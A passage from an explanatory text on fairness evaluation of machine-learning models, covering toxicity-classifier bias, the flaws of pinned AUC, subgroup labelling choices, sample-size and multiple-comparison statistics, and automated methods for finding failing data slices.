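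Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that the model did well on its original test set, and that Jigsaw had checked the human ratings in the training data. Users still found that it flagged harmless comments containing identity terms. A second audit of the training data showed that raters had labelled most comments with terms for race, religion or gender as toxic. Those labels could all have been correct, because some groups receive a lot of abuse. A model trained on such comments can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

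Mitchell and colleagues used artificial sentences for the card. The test set's creators had written templates and filled them with different identity terms, so that each term appeared in both toxic and harmless sentences. Real comments would have made it hard to separate the model's errors from real differences between groups, because groups that receive more abuse appear in more toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge in the card that templates cover only a narrow range of what people write.

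Version 1 of the model did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5, released after Jigsaw worked on the problem, performed much more evenly across terms. Mitchell and colleagues took this as evidence that every new version of a model needs an updated card.

The card's factors were limited to identity terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race, but toxicity scores also varied by language. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, a sentence in which a man offers his story "as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. In *Toxic Bias*, Petter Törnberg, Silvia Giordano and colleagues found significantly higher scores for German content than for content in other languages across several datasets. The difference persisted with different translations.

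These errors also affected research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically, including in tests of language models. Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Pinned AUC and its flaw

The toxicity card reports pinned AUC. An ordinary AUC for comments that mention gay people compares those comments only with each other. If the model scored all of them far too high, the AUC could still be perfect, because the toxic ones would still rank above the harmless ones. But a website normally applies one threshold to all comments, and many harmless comments about gay people would score above it. Pinned AUC was an attempt to catch such shifts. The tester makes a sample with half its comments from the subgroup and half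 from the whole test set (the background), and calculates the AUC of that sample.

The measure's own developers later found a flaw. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that it is a weighted average of four AUCs, one for each way of pairing a toxic comment with a harmless one. The weight of each AUC is its share of all the pairs. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments in both halves, every weight is 25%. The weights change if two thirds of the subgroup's comments are toxic:

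| Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | Weight if balanced | Weight if two thirds of the subgroup is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 25% | 26% |
| Subgroup | Subgroup | 25% | 23% |
| Subgroup | Background | 25% | 34% |
| Background | Subgroup | 25% | 17% |

When a model scores the subgroup too high, the errors appear in the bottom row, where harmless comments from the subgroup outrank toxic ones from elsewhere. In the row above, the inflated scores help put the pairs in the right order. The skewed mixture gives less weight to the bottom row and more to the row above, so the pinned AUC rises even though the model has not changed.

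Borkan and colleagues showed this effect with the template sentences. They removed a random half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Version 1's pinned AUC for the term rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Version 6 had less bias to conceal, and its pinned AUC rose from 0.96 to 0.97.

The flaw does not undermine the sample card's main finding, because the template set was balanced by design. But it affects anyone who uses pinned AUC on real comments, where the share of toxic comments varies between groups. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested the measure for model cards without mentioning this limitation.

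The same team proposed replacements in Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Three of them are AUCs for separate kinds of pairs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the model cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless ones from the subgroup. A low value points to false alarms about the subgroup.
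- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic ones from the subgroup. A low value points to missed abuse.

Two further measures, the average equality gaps, compare toxic comments with toxic ones and harmless comments with harmless ones. For toxic comments, the formula is:

gap = ½ − probability that a random toxic background comment scores above a random toxic subgroup comment

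The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. It is zero when neither group tends to score higher, and positive when the subgroup does. The gaps can reveal a shift in scores that is too small to put any pair in the wrong order, which all three AUCs would miss. But none of the five measures detects a wider spread in the subgroup's scores around the same averages, as long as the scores of toxic and harmless comments don't overlap.

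Borkan and colleagues also released nearly two million real comments with human labels. For 450,000 of these, annotators had recorded which identities the text mentioned, so developers no longer had to rely on templates alone.

### Choices to make and document

Pinned AUC shows how much a result can depend on a technical choice that few readers would notice. Barocas and colleagues, nearly all of them at Microsoft, set out the choices involved in subgroup testing and asked evaluators to document each choice and the reason for it. Their main example is face recognition.

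Barocas and colleagues begin with the purpose of the evaluation. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance and has to account for every other possible explanation for a difference between subgroups. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible problems and can be much less strict. They consider most of the famous evaluations exploratory, so presenting such a result as proof in a model card overstates the evidence.

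It also matters who does the testing. Developers know how their system works and can examine its parts before release. Outsiders are more credible when the results embarrass the company, and they may notice problems developers overlook. But they often have less money and can usually only feed the system inputs and record its outputs.

The evaluator then decides how much of the system to test. If one program detects faces and a second identifies them, a test that uses only detected faces will leave out everyone the first program missed. Testing where the system is used can also include the people who act on its results, such as a guard who decides whether to open a door, but it costs more, and outsiders may not have access.

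Barocas and colleagues give the most space to the source of the data.

| Source | Advantages | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often has few people from small groups, and may lack labels for group membership |
| Data scraped from the web | Evaluators can seek out groups that other datasets lack | Licences may be unclear, and the people in the data may not have consented |
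| Data from actual use | Reflects the real users and conditions | May still contain few people from small groups, and outsiders may not be able to use it |
| New data from participants | People can describe themselves, give consent and receive payment | Slow and expensive |

Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one existing dataset and 4.4% of another, so Gender Shades collected portraits from the parliamentary websites of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The resulting set was roughly balanced, with fairly constant lighting and poses, but it did not account for age, glasses or hairstyle.

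Evaluators can handle additional factors, such as lighting, in three ways. They can use data that match real conditions, hold a factor constant, or test a range of values. Holding a factor constant makes the comparison cleaner but can hide a failure. For example, poor light affects face detection more for people with darker skin, so testing only in good light would miss the difference. Testing a range of values is the most conclusive but needs the most data.

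The way a card presents its figures also influences readers. Success rates of 99% and 90% both sound high, but the corresponding error rates, 1% and 10%, show clearly that errors are ten times as frequent for one group. Barocas and colleagues recall that the US standards agency NIST preferred error rates because it had noticed that readers stop paying attention to differences between numbers close to 100%.

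The evaluator has to decide what to publish. If the data and code are public, others can check the result and test more systems, but they can also use the data to build systems that harm the groups it describes. Gender Shades limited its photos to non-commercial research, so companies could not use them to test their own products.

### Labelling race and gender

The hardest of these choices is whether to record people's race and gender at all. The main argument for recording them is that some of the most disadvantaged groups are defined by race or gender, and evaluators cannot measure how a model treats a group if they do not know who belongs to it. Leaving the information out does not make a model fair. Bhat and colleagues quote a card in which a company presents the absence of demographic data as a way to avoid bias, with no further discussion. Other inputs can be related to race or gender,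 and without labels the company would have trouble finding out whether they caused a problem.

Labelling people by race or gender can be inaccurate and harmful. These are social categories whose boundaries vary between cultures and change over time, and an official document may record a different category from the one a person would choose. Guessing from a photo adds errors and, as Barocas and colleagues argue, can stigmatise people by implying that everyone in a group looks a certain way. A dataset that records group membership can also be dangerous to the people in it. Some of them may not want the evaluation to happen, whatever its benefits, and it is unclear who should decide. Even asking for volunteers puts extra work on groups already at a disadvantage.

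Inaccurate group labels also distort the results. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% in one group and 5% in another group of the same size. If annotators randomly assign 10% of each group to the other group, the measured rates will be 18.5% and 6.5%, and the gap will shrink from 15 points to 12. If annotators make more mistakes on the same photos that confuse the model, the measured gap could shrink further or widen instead.

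Mitchell and colleagues left open whether datasets should always include such labels. When datasets do include them, they recommend using people's own descriptions of themselves or stating clearly that the labels record how others perceived them. If neither is possible, they suggest using datasets of public figures whose identities are publicly known. Barocas and colleagues mention a collection of videos from Facebook AI in which paid actors agreed to take part and stated their own age and gender. A single label may still be too simple because, according to guidance from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, a person can belong to several racial groups at once.

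Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by using visible properties, such as skin tone, hairstyle or glasses. This works well when the property itself is of interest. For example, a company can test whether its face detector fails on people with glasses without asking about anyone's identity. But somebody still has to decide what counts as short hair, and results by hair length do not show how well the model performs for women. If evaluators use skin tone as a stand-in for race, most of the original problems return.

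Some tests need no information about individuals. The toxicity scorer's template sentences, for example, are grouped by a word in the text, not by the writer's identity, so they can show whether a model penalises comments about gay people but not comments by them. Developers can also report results by camera, lighting or image size, as Nvidia did for PeopleNet. These results can help developers fix problems, but they still need to test by race or gender to find out whether the model works equally well for those groups.

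## How many test cases each subgroup needs

Breaking down a result by subgroup leaves fewer test cases for each figure, so each figure depends more on chance. The fracture model's sensitivity of 80% comes from 100 fractures. If 10 of those were in small children and the model found 8, its sensitivity for small children would also be 80%, but one more miss would have lowered it to 70%.

### Confidence intervals for small subgroups

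A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula for an observed rate p in n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), which works well with thousands of cases but badly with ten. If a model finds 8 of 10 fractures, the interval runs from 55% to 105%, even though no rate can exceed 100%. If it finds all 10, the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the true rate is still uncertain.

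Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative for small test sets. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the candidate true rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

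For 8 out of 10, that is (0.992 ± 0.314) ÷ 1.384, or 49% to 94%.

| Fractures found | Observed sensitivity | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on 80,000 simulated test sets with known true accuracy. With 100 questions per set, the textbook "95%" intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which Mitchell and colleagues used for the smile detector's card, also gave intervals that were too narrow when the test set was small.

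Under the rule of three, a model that makes no errors on n cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1−r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is close to 3/n. A model that gets all 60 images from a subgroup right could therefore still be wrong 5% of the time. Showing that its error rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases without an error. The rule is accurate for more than about 30 cases.

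All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, which is often untrue. Ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test is only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

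Ignoring such clusters can change the conclusion. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a test of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, the combination of race and gender appeared to affect the error rate beyond the separate effects of each. When they averaged each speaker's results first, the evidence for that extra effect disappeared, but the separate effects remained.

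### Cases needed to detect a gap

Before collecting data, a tester can work out how many cases it takes to detect a gap of a given size. For two subgroups with n cases each, a useful approximation is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1−p) ÷ d²

Each subgroup needs about n = 16p(1−p)/d² test cases, where p is the average of the two rates being compared and d is the gap between them. The standard error of that gap is √(2p(1−p)/n). For a test at the 5% level to detect a real gap 80% of the time, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test, plus 0.84 for the 80%). Setting d to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16.

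Detecting a 5-point gap around 90%, such as 92.5% against 87.5%, therefore takes 16 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 580 cases in each subgroup. A test of that size would still miss the gap one time in five. Because the formula squares d, a gap half as large takes four times as many cases, about 2,300 per subgroup. When a small subgroup is compared with a very large one, the small one needs only about half as many cases, because the large one adds almost no uncertainty.

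Only positive cases count toward sensitivity. If sensitivity is around 90%, the tester needs 580 positive cases in each subgroup. That requires about 5,800 cases per subgroup if 10% of cases are positive, and 58,000 if 1% are. The fracture test set has only 100 fractures. An even split between two subgroups would leave 50 in each, enough to detect a gap in sensitivity of about 23 points.

Some subgroups are so small that even an extreme result is not evidence of a disparity. Suppose a model rejects half of all loan applicants, including all four from one subgroup. Four rejections out of four would happen by chance one time in 16, or 6.25%, so the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest share of rejections that would count as evidence for each subgroup size and overall rejection rate.

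### How intersections multiply

Five factors with four levels each, such as four age bands or four makes of X-ray machine, make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or cells. A test set of 20,000 cases would average about 20 cases per cell, and at 10% prevalence only about two of those would be positive. Getting 580 cases into every cell would take almost 600,000 cases.

Subgroups in real populations also differ in size. Herlihy and colleagues divided a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients from US hospital records into 32 subgroups by race, sex and age. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were 80 or older, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 subgroups had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often leave out such small subgroups or merge them into a category like "other", which can hide the failures that a breakdown should reveal.

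*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes how, as subgroups get finer, the uncertainty of each measured gap eventually exceeds the gap itself. Developers who train a model to close all its measured gaps may then be correcting noise. The paper's method corrects only gaps that are statistically clear, so it leaves a real gap in a small subgroup uncorrected if there is not enough data to establish it.

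### False alarms

Even with enough cases in each subgroup, testing many subgroups produces false alarms. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level will still show one 5% of the time. If a model does equally well in 100 subgroups, about five will appear to differ by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 subgroups, each test uses 0.05% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% at most. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. Detecting a 5-point gap around 90% takes about 1,350 cases per subgroup instead of 580.

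The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags. The tester calculates a p-value for each subgroup, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, and sorts these from smallest to largest. With 100 tests and a 5% limit, the smallest has a limit of 0.0005, the second 0.0010, the third 0.0015 and so on. The tester finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then flags that subgroup and all those before it. In this example, the other 94 p-values are above 0.05:

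| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | No correction | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | Flag | – | Flag |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | Flag | – | Flag |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Flag | – | Flag |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0025 | Flag | – | – |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | Flag | – | – |

The right correction depends on what the tester wants to claim. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying that a model is good enough for a subgroup from flagging a subgroup where it may not be. A false certificate can do more damage than a false flag, so they limit the chance of even one false certificate, as Bonferroni does, and use Benjamini–Hochberg for flags.

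They applied the second approach to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records on 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than five points above average, and accepted a false discovery rate of 10%. The method flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate for African-American defendants. They traced it more precisely to younger African-American defendants and showed that the problem affected young people more generally.

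A correction for multiple comparisons only works if it covers every comparison the tester made, not just the ones they want to report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects across all pairs of models and all benchmark subsets in the analysis.

These corrections do not make the measured gaps accurate. The lowest of many noisy scores is still partly due to bad luck. Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate in all 1,024 cells, with 20 cases in each. The worst cell will typically have seven or eight errors, an accuracy of 65% or 60%, while about 120 cells will have none. If the worst cell is tested on new cases, its expected accuracy is 90%.

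### Collecting cases where they are needed

The simplest remedy is to collect more cases from the small subgroups. Six of the 5,000 diabetes patients were Hispanic women aged 80 or over, so a random sample would need more than 480,000 patients to include 580 of these women. A hospital network that searched its records for them would need to find only 580.

Targeted collection changes the mix of the test set, so to calculate the overall score, the tester has to weight each subgroup's score by its real share of the population. Targeted collection can also introduce differences between subgroups. Gender Shades, for example, did not account for image resolution, as Barocas and colleagues note. If the portraits on the African and European parliamentary websites differed in resolution, that could explain some of the measured gap.

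Adaptive sampling means choosing where to collect more cases as the results come in. Suppose a hospital can afford expert labels for 10,000 images from 100 subgroups. If it labels 100 images from each subgroup, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about six points. The hospital could instead label 50 from each, then use the other 5,000 labels on the ten subgroups with the lowest scores. The 500 new images for each of those subgroups would reduce the margin to under three points.

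The risk is that a subgroup with a real problem scores well by chance in the first round and is not tested further. The first-round scores of the chosen ten will also be too low on average, for the same reason as the worst score among the 1,024 cells, so the final estimate should use only the new images. A tester who keeps adding cases and stops as soon as a gap appears will raise more false alarms than the stated 5%, unless the method accounts for repeated checks. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies interactive audits that look for the largest gap between any two groups, and points out that a reliable answer requires information on all the groups.

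### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

When more cases aren't available, a statistical model can use results from similar subgroups. The six Hispanic women aged 80 or over are too few for a reliable estimate on their own, but the model can also use results from the other Hispanic patients, other women and other people of that age in the test set.

The simplest version moves each subgroup's score towards the average, and small subgroups furthest. Suppose the average accuracy is 90% and true accuracies typically vary between subgroups by about five points. A subgroup that scores 70% on 20 cases would get an adjusted estimate of about 83%, because such a low score is probably partly bad luck. With 500 cases, the estimate would be about 71%, because chance could explain very little of the shortfall.

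Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression moves each score towards a prediction based on the subgroup's characteristics:

1. Calculate the ordinary result for each subgroup.
2. Describe each subgroup by its race, age band and sex, and by averages such as the number of hospital stays in the previous year. Also give each subgroup a term of its own, so that the model can represent a subgroup that fits no pattern.
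3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the results from these descriptions, giving more weight to larger subgroups. Add a penalty for every characteristic the regression uses, in proportion to the size of its effect.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty by checking which setting best predicts data left out of the fit.

The regression reproduces the ordinary results without a penalty, and gives every subgroup the same average when the penalty is very strong. The best penalty strength is usually in between.

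The researchers tested structured regression on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They drew samples of 5,000 from 73,988 admissions and compared the estimates with the results on the full data, which they treated as the truth. Structured regression was much more accurate than the ordinary method, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods that pull scores towards an average were about as accurate as structured regression. Structured regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A competing method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

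Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to adding about 56% more cases. That is a useful gain, but the subgroup of six would need almost a hundred times as many cases to reach 580. Even with structured regression, the intervals for the false negative rates were wide and mostly overlapped. Herlihy and colleagues concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model served all subgroups equally well.

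Borrowing strength can also hide the failures a tester is looking for. In the speech recognition data, the method pulled the estimates for Black men, who had the highest error rate, and white women, who had the lowest, towards the mean. If a model fails badly on one small subgroup and works well on all similar ones, the adjusted estimate will make the failure look milder. A card that reports adjusted estimates should also give the raw results and the number of cases. Herlihy and colleagues tested their method in only two domains and say that other domains need further validation.

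### Checking a very large number of subgroups

With five factors of four levels each, a computer can easily check every cell and every broader subgroup defined by only some of the factors. This becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion subgroups, even without counting those defined by the absence of an attribute.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) showed in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that the main obstacle in this situation is computing time. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the number of attributes, not with the number of subgroups. This is possible because they multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the population and require the product to stay below a limit. With a limit of 1%, a subgroup with 20% of the people may have a gap of up to 5 points, and one with 2% may have a gap of up to 50. The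 result therefore offers little protection to very small subgroups, which still need enough cases of their own.

To show that the search is hard, they proved that it is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory called weak agnostic learning, which is the task of finding a rule that beats chance when no rule fits perfectly. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants, but 70% of those in a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population. Guessing "approved" for members of the subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time, which is better than chance. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance from the protected attributes leads to a subgroup with a gap. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can always find such a rule, even among simple ones such as "female and over 60 and disabled".

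This is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfairly treated subgroups in a dataset on crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, and to train models with smaller gaps. But such a search can miss an unfairly treated subgroup. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that it is hard even to determine whether one exists. For some well-behaved kinds of data, however, the paper gives an efficient method that tests whether the data are of that kind and, if they pass, can guarantee that there is no large violation.

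### Exploratory and confirmatory tests

An exploratory test only looks for possible problems, so missing a real failure may be worse than following up a false alarm, and a tester can reasonably use a loose threshold for flagging gaps. The tester should still report how many subgroups they examined, because a gap that stands out among five subgroups is stronger evidence of a real failure than the same gap among 500.

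In a confirmatory test, the tester chooses the subgroups, measure, operating point, number of cases and any correction before seeing the results. Such a test could check whether the fracture model's sensitivity is lower for children under five than for adults. Barocas and colleagues add that the test set needs enough data from each group, in roughly equal amounts. They consider such tests most feasible when they cover a few important groups and few other factors affect performance.

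Finding a subgroup and evaluating it require different test cases. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) warns that using the same data for both can overstate the evidence. Small subgroups are particularly risky because they are hard to measure and easy to find by chance. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the test set, using one part to find suspicious subgroups and the other to test them. An even split halves the cases for each step, which makes the confidence intervals about 40% wider and may leave almost no cases from a rare subgroup in one part.

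Collecting new cases for the second step avoids that loss, and the first step reduces how many are needed. If an exploratory search narrows 100 subgroups to five, the Bonferroni correction only covers five tests. Detecting a 5-point gap around 90% then takes about 840 new cases from each of the five, or 4,200 in total, compared with about 135,000 for a confirmatory test of all 100.

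## Finding failing subgroups that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the weak results for untreated collapsed lungs in a public X-ray collection that did not record chest drains, so no breakdown by recorded attributes could have revealed the problem. Such hidden stratification can occur wherever a class has unlabelled subtypes. "Lung cancer", for example, covers tumours in the centre of the lung and tumours near its edge. A model is more likely to fail on a subtype that is rare, has unreliable labels or shows only subtle signs. It can also fail when the other images of the class contain a giveaway, such as a drain.

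### Labelling subtypes, reviewing errors and clustering

Experts can decide in advance which subtypes matter and label them in the test set, without relabelling the much larger training set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a public collection of limb X-rays that its creators had labelled only as normal or abnormal. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Part of the problem was that the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. A professional body could agree on a standard list of subtypes for everyone to report. But a list covers only the subtypes its writers thought of, and a new treatment or disease can make it out of date.

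An expert can instead look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. This takes less labelling because the reviewer labels only the subtypes that look suspicious. But this method finds only the patterns the reviewer notices, and a rare subtype with three or four errors may never stand out.

The third method is to let an algorithm sort the images and then compare error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple procedure:

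1. Take all test images of one class, such as collapsed lungs. For each image, record the list of numbers that the network calculates just before its final answer. Similar lists mean that the network processed the images in a similar way.
2. Sort the images into k clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. Do this for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
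3. For each k, consider only clusters with more than 100 images and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are furthest apart.

For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The procedure failed on the limb X-rays, where hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%, although the model's AUC differed widely between these subtypes. Clustering can only separate subtypes that already differ in the network's internal representation.

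The researchers could judge both results because a radiologist had already labelled the subtypes. Without those labels, a tester would have two groups of X-rays and would still need to work out how they differed.

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

In a table of patients or customers, the attributes are on record, but the failing subgroup may be a combination that nobody thought to list. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a program called Slice Finder to search for such combinations. A slice is the set of cases that meet one or more conditions, such as "lives in Germany and is male". The search works from broad slices to narrow ones:

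1. Divide numerical attributes into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29.
2. Compare each slice that has a single condition with all the other cases. The measure is the model's loss, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the predicted probability moves away from the right answer.
3. Report a slice if its loss is higher by a statistically significant amount and the effect size is large enough.
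4. Leave the reported slices as they are, add a second condition to the rest, and test again. Continue until there are enough slices to report.

The effect size shows how large the gap is compared with the ordinary variation between cases:

effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) ÷ √(variance inside + variance outside)

Slice Finder tests both effect size and statistical significance because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a big dataset. It also limits false alarms from comparing many subgroups. In one example, a model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its average loss was 0.35 overall and 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates, a fairly small effect size of 0.33.

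SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm introduced in 2021, ranks slices by a single score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (error rate in slice ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases ÷ cases in slice − 1)

The user chooses α, between 0 and 1. With α = 0.95, a slice that holds 10% of the cases and has three times the average error rate scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.45. A slice with 1% of the cases and five times the average error rate scores −1.15, so SliceLine would not report it. A tester worried about small groups needs a higher α. SliceLine also uses the score to save time. An extra condition can only remove cases and errors from a slice, so the program can calculate the best score any narrower slice could reach and skip the narrower slices that cannot make the list. *AutoSlicer* (2022) saves time by discarding slices below a minimum size and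 extending the most statistically promising ones first.

An exhaustive search can still return too many slices to review. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, ran Slice Finder on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They built the model for the study to imitate one already in use, and tested it on 60,998 hospital stays. Slice Finder checked 34,716 slices defined by up to two conditions and flagged 748, many of which contained mostly the same patients.

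Their own method, AFISP, first finds the patients on whom the model performs worst. It estimates the model's expected loss for each patient from 91 attributes, such as age, other illnesses and type of admission, and ranks the patients by it. The AUC was 0.986 for all patients but 0.919 for the worst 5%. The researchers set the lowest acceptable AUC at 0.944, the result of a simpler model, and the AUC for the worst 10% of patients was below that. A second algorithm then searched for short rules that describe those patients, and significance and effect-size tests removed the weak rules.

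That left 13 subgroups, all of which were also among Slice Finder's 748. The lowest AUC was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 rules combined two conditions, so a breakdown by single attributes would have missed them. Retraining with more patients from the worst subgroup narrowed that subgroup's gap and raised the overall AUC.

A shorter list may omit a failing subgroup. When the researchers planted one failing subgroup in simulated data, Slice Finder found it in 94.6% of 50 trials and AFISP in 83.4%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Neither program can find a subgroup that is missing from the test data. If the data include almost no patients with HIV, for example, no search will show that the model fails on them. The researchers used the same records, all from one hospital network, both to find the subgroups and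 to measure the gaps, so the gaps may be smaller in other data.

### Clustering images by content and error

A photograph or X-ray has no columns to search. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a clustering method for such data that takes the model's errors into account. It has three steps:

1. Embed: a separate, pretrained model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For ordinary photos this is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP gives a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" similar embeddings.
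2. Slice: an algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction. A typical cluster might hold pictures of empty sky that the model labelled "bird".
3. Describe: the method compares each cluster with the embeddings of many phrases and returns the phrase that fits best.

The second step uses a mixture model, which treats every image as having come from one of several clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions. The algorithm adjusts the clusters until the observed images are as probable as possible, where the probability of one image is the sum over all clusters of:

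P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × P(label | cluster)^γ × P(prediction | cluster)^γ

The vertical bar means "given". As γ increases, the clusters shift from reflecting mainly what the images show to reflecting mainly whether the model was right.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which they knew the failing subgroup. They made the subgroup rare in the training data, mislabelled its examples or linked it to a misleading clue. The data were photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified only 36% of the subgroups, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

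Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, improved on this by making coherence an explicit goal. They link each image to those with the most similar embeddings, then choose a set of images that maximises the total loss plus a bonus for every link inside the set. On a public benchmark from Domino's developers, between 47% and 61% of the ten most typical images in a discovered set belonged to the known failing subgroup, depending on the type of failure, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. Yu and colleagues also point out that such benchmarks score methods only on finding subgroups that somebody has already labelled, so finding a different, genuine failure does not improve a method's score.

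### Concepts and missing attributes

An automatic description of a cluster comes from a different model, so it may have little to do with why the model being tested failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derive their answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the answers on misclassified images, clusters those images by their predicted concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that define it.

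The results can be more informative than a caption. In Waterbirds, the test with birds pasted onto land or water, one cluster contained landbirds that the model had mistaken for waterbirds. CB-SLICE traced these errors to a wrong prediction of "medium size" as well as to the water in the background. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The background alone doesn't explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly.

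CB-SLICE matched or beat Domino and three other methods on nearly every measure in four benchmarks. But the concept lists included the clues behind the planted failures, such as the background in Waterbirds, so the benchmarks don't show how well the method works when the relevant concept is missing from the list. CB-SLICE also requires a concept bottleneck model, which most developers don't use.

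Another option is to create the missing attributes and then search them. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start from a list of conditions that safety experts consider relevant, such as a pedestrian's age or clothing colour. CLIP labels every image for each condition, and SliceLine searches the labels. Since CLIP makes mistakes, especially with distant or partly hidden people, the researchers correct the measured error rates:

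true error rate in subgroup = (e₁ × q − e₂ × (1 − p)) ÷ (p + q − 1)

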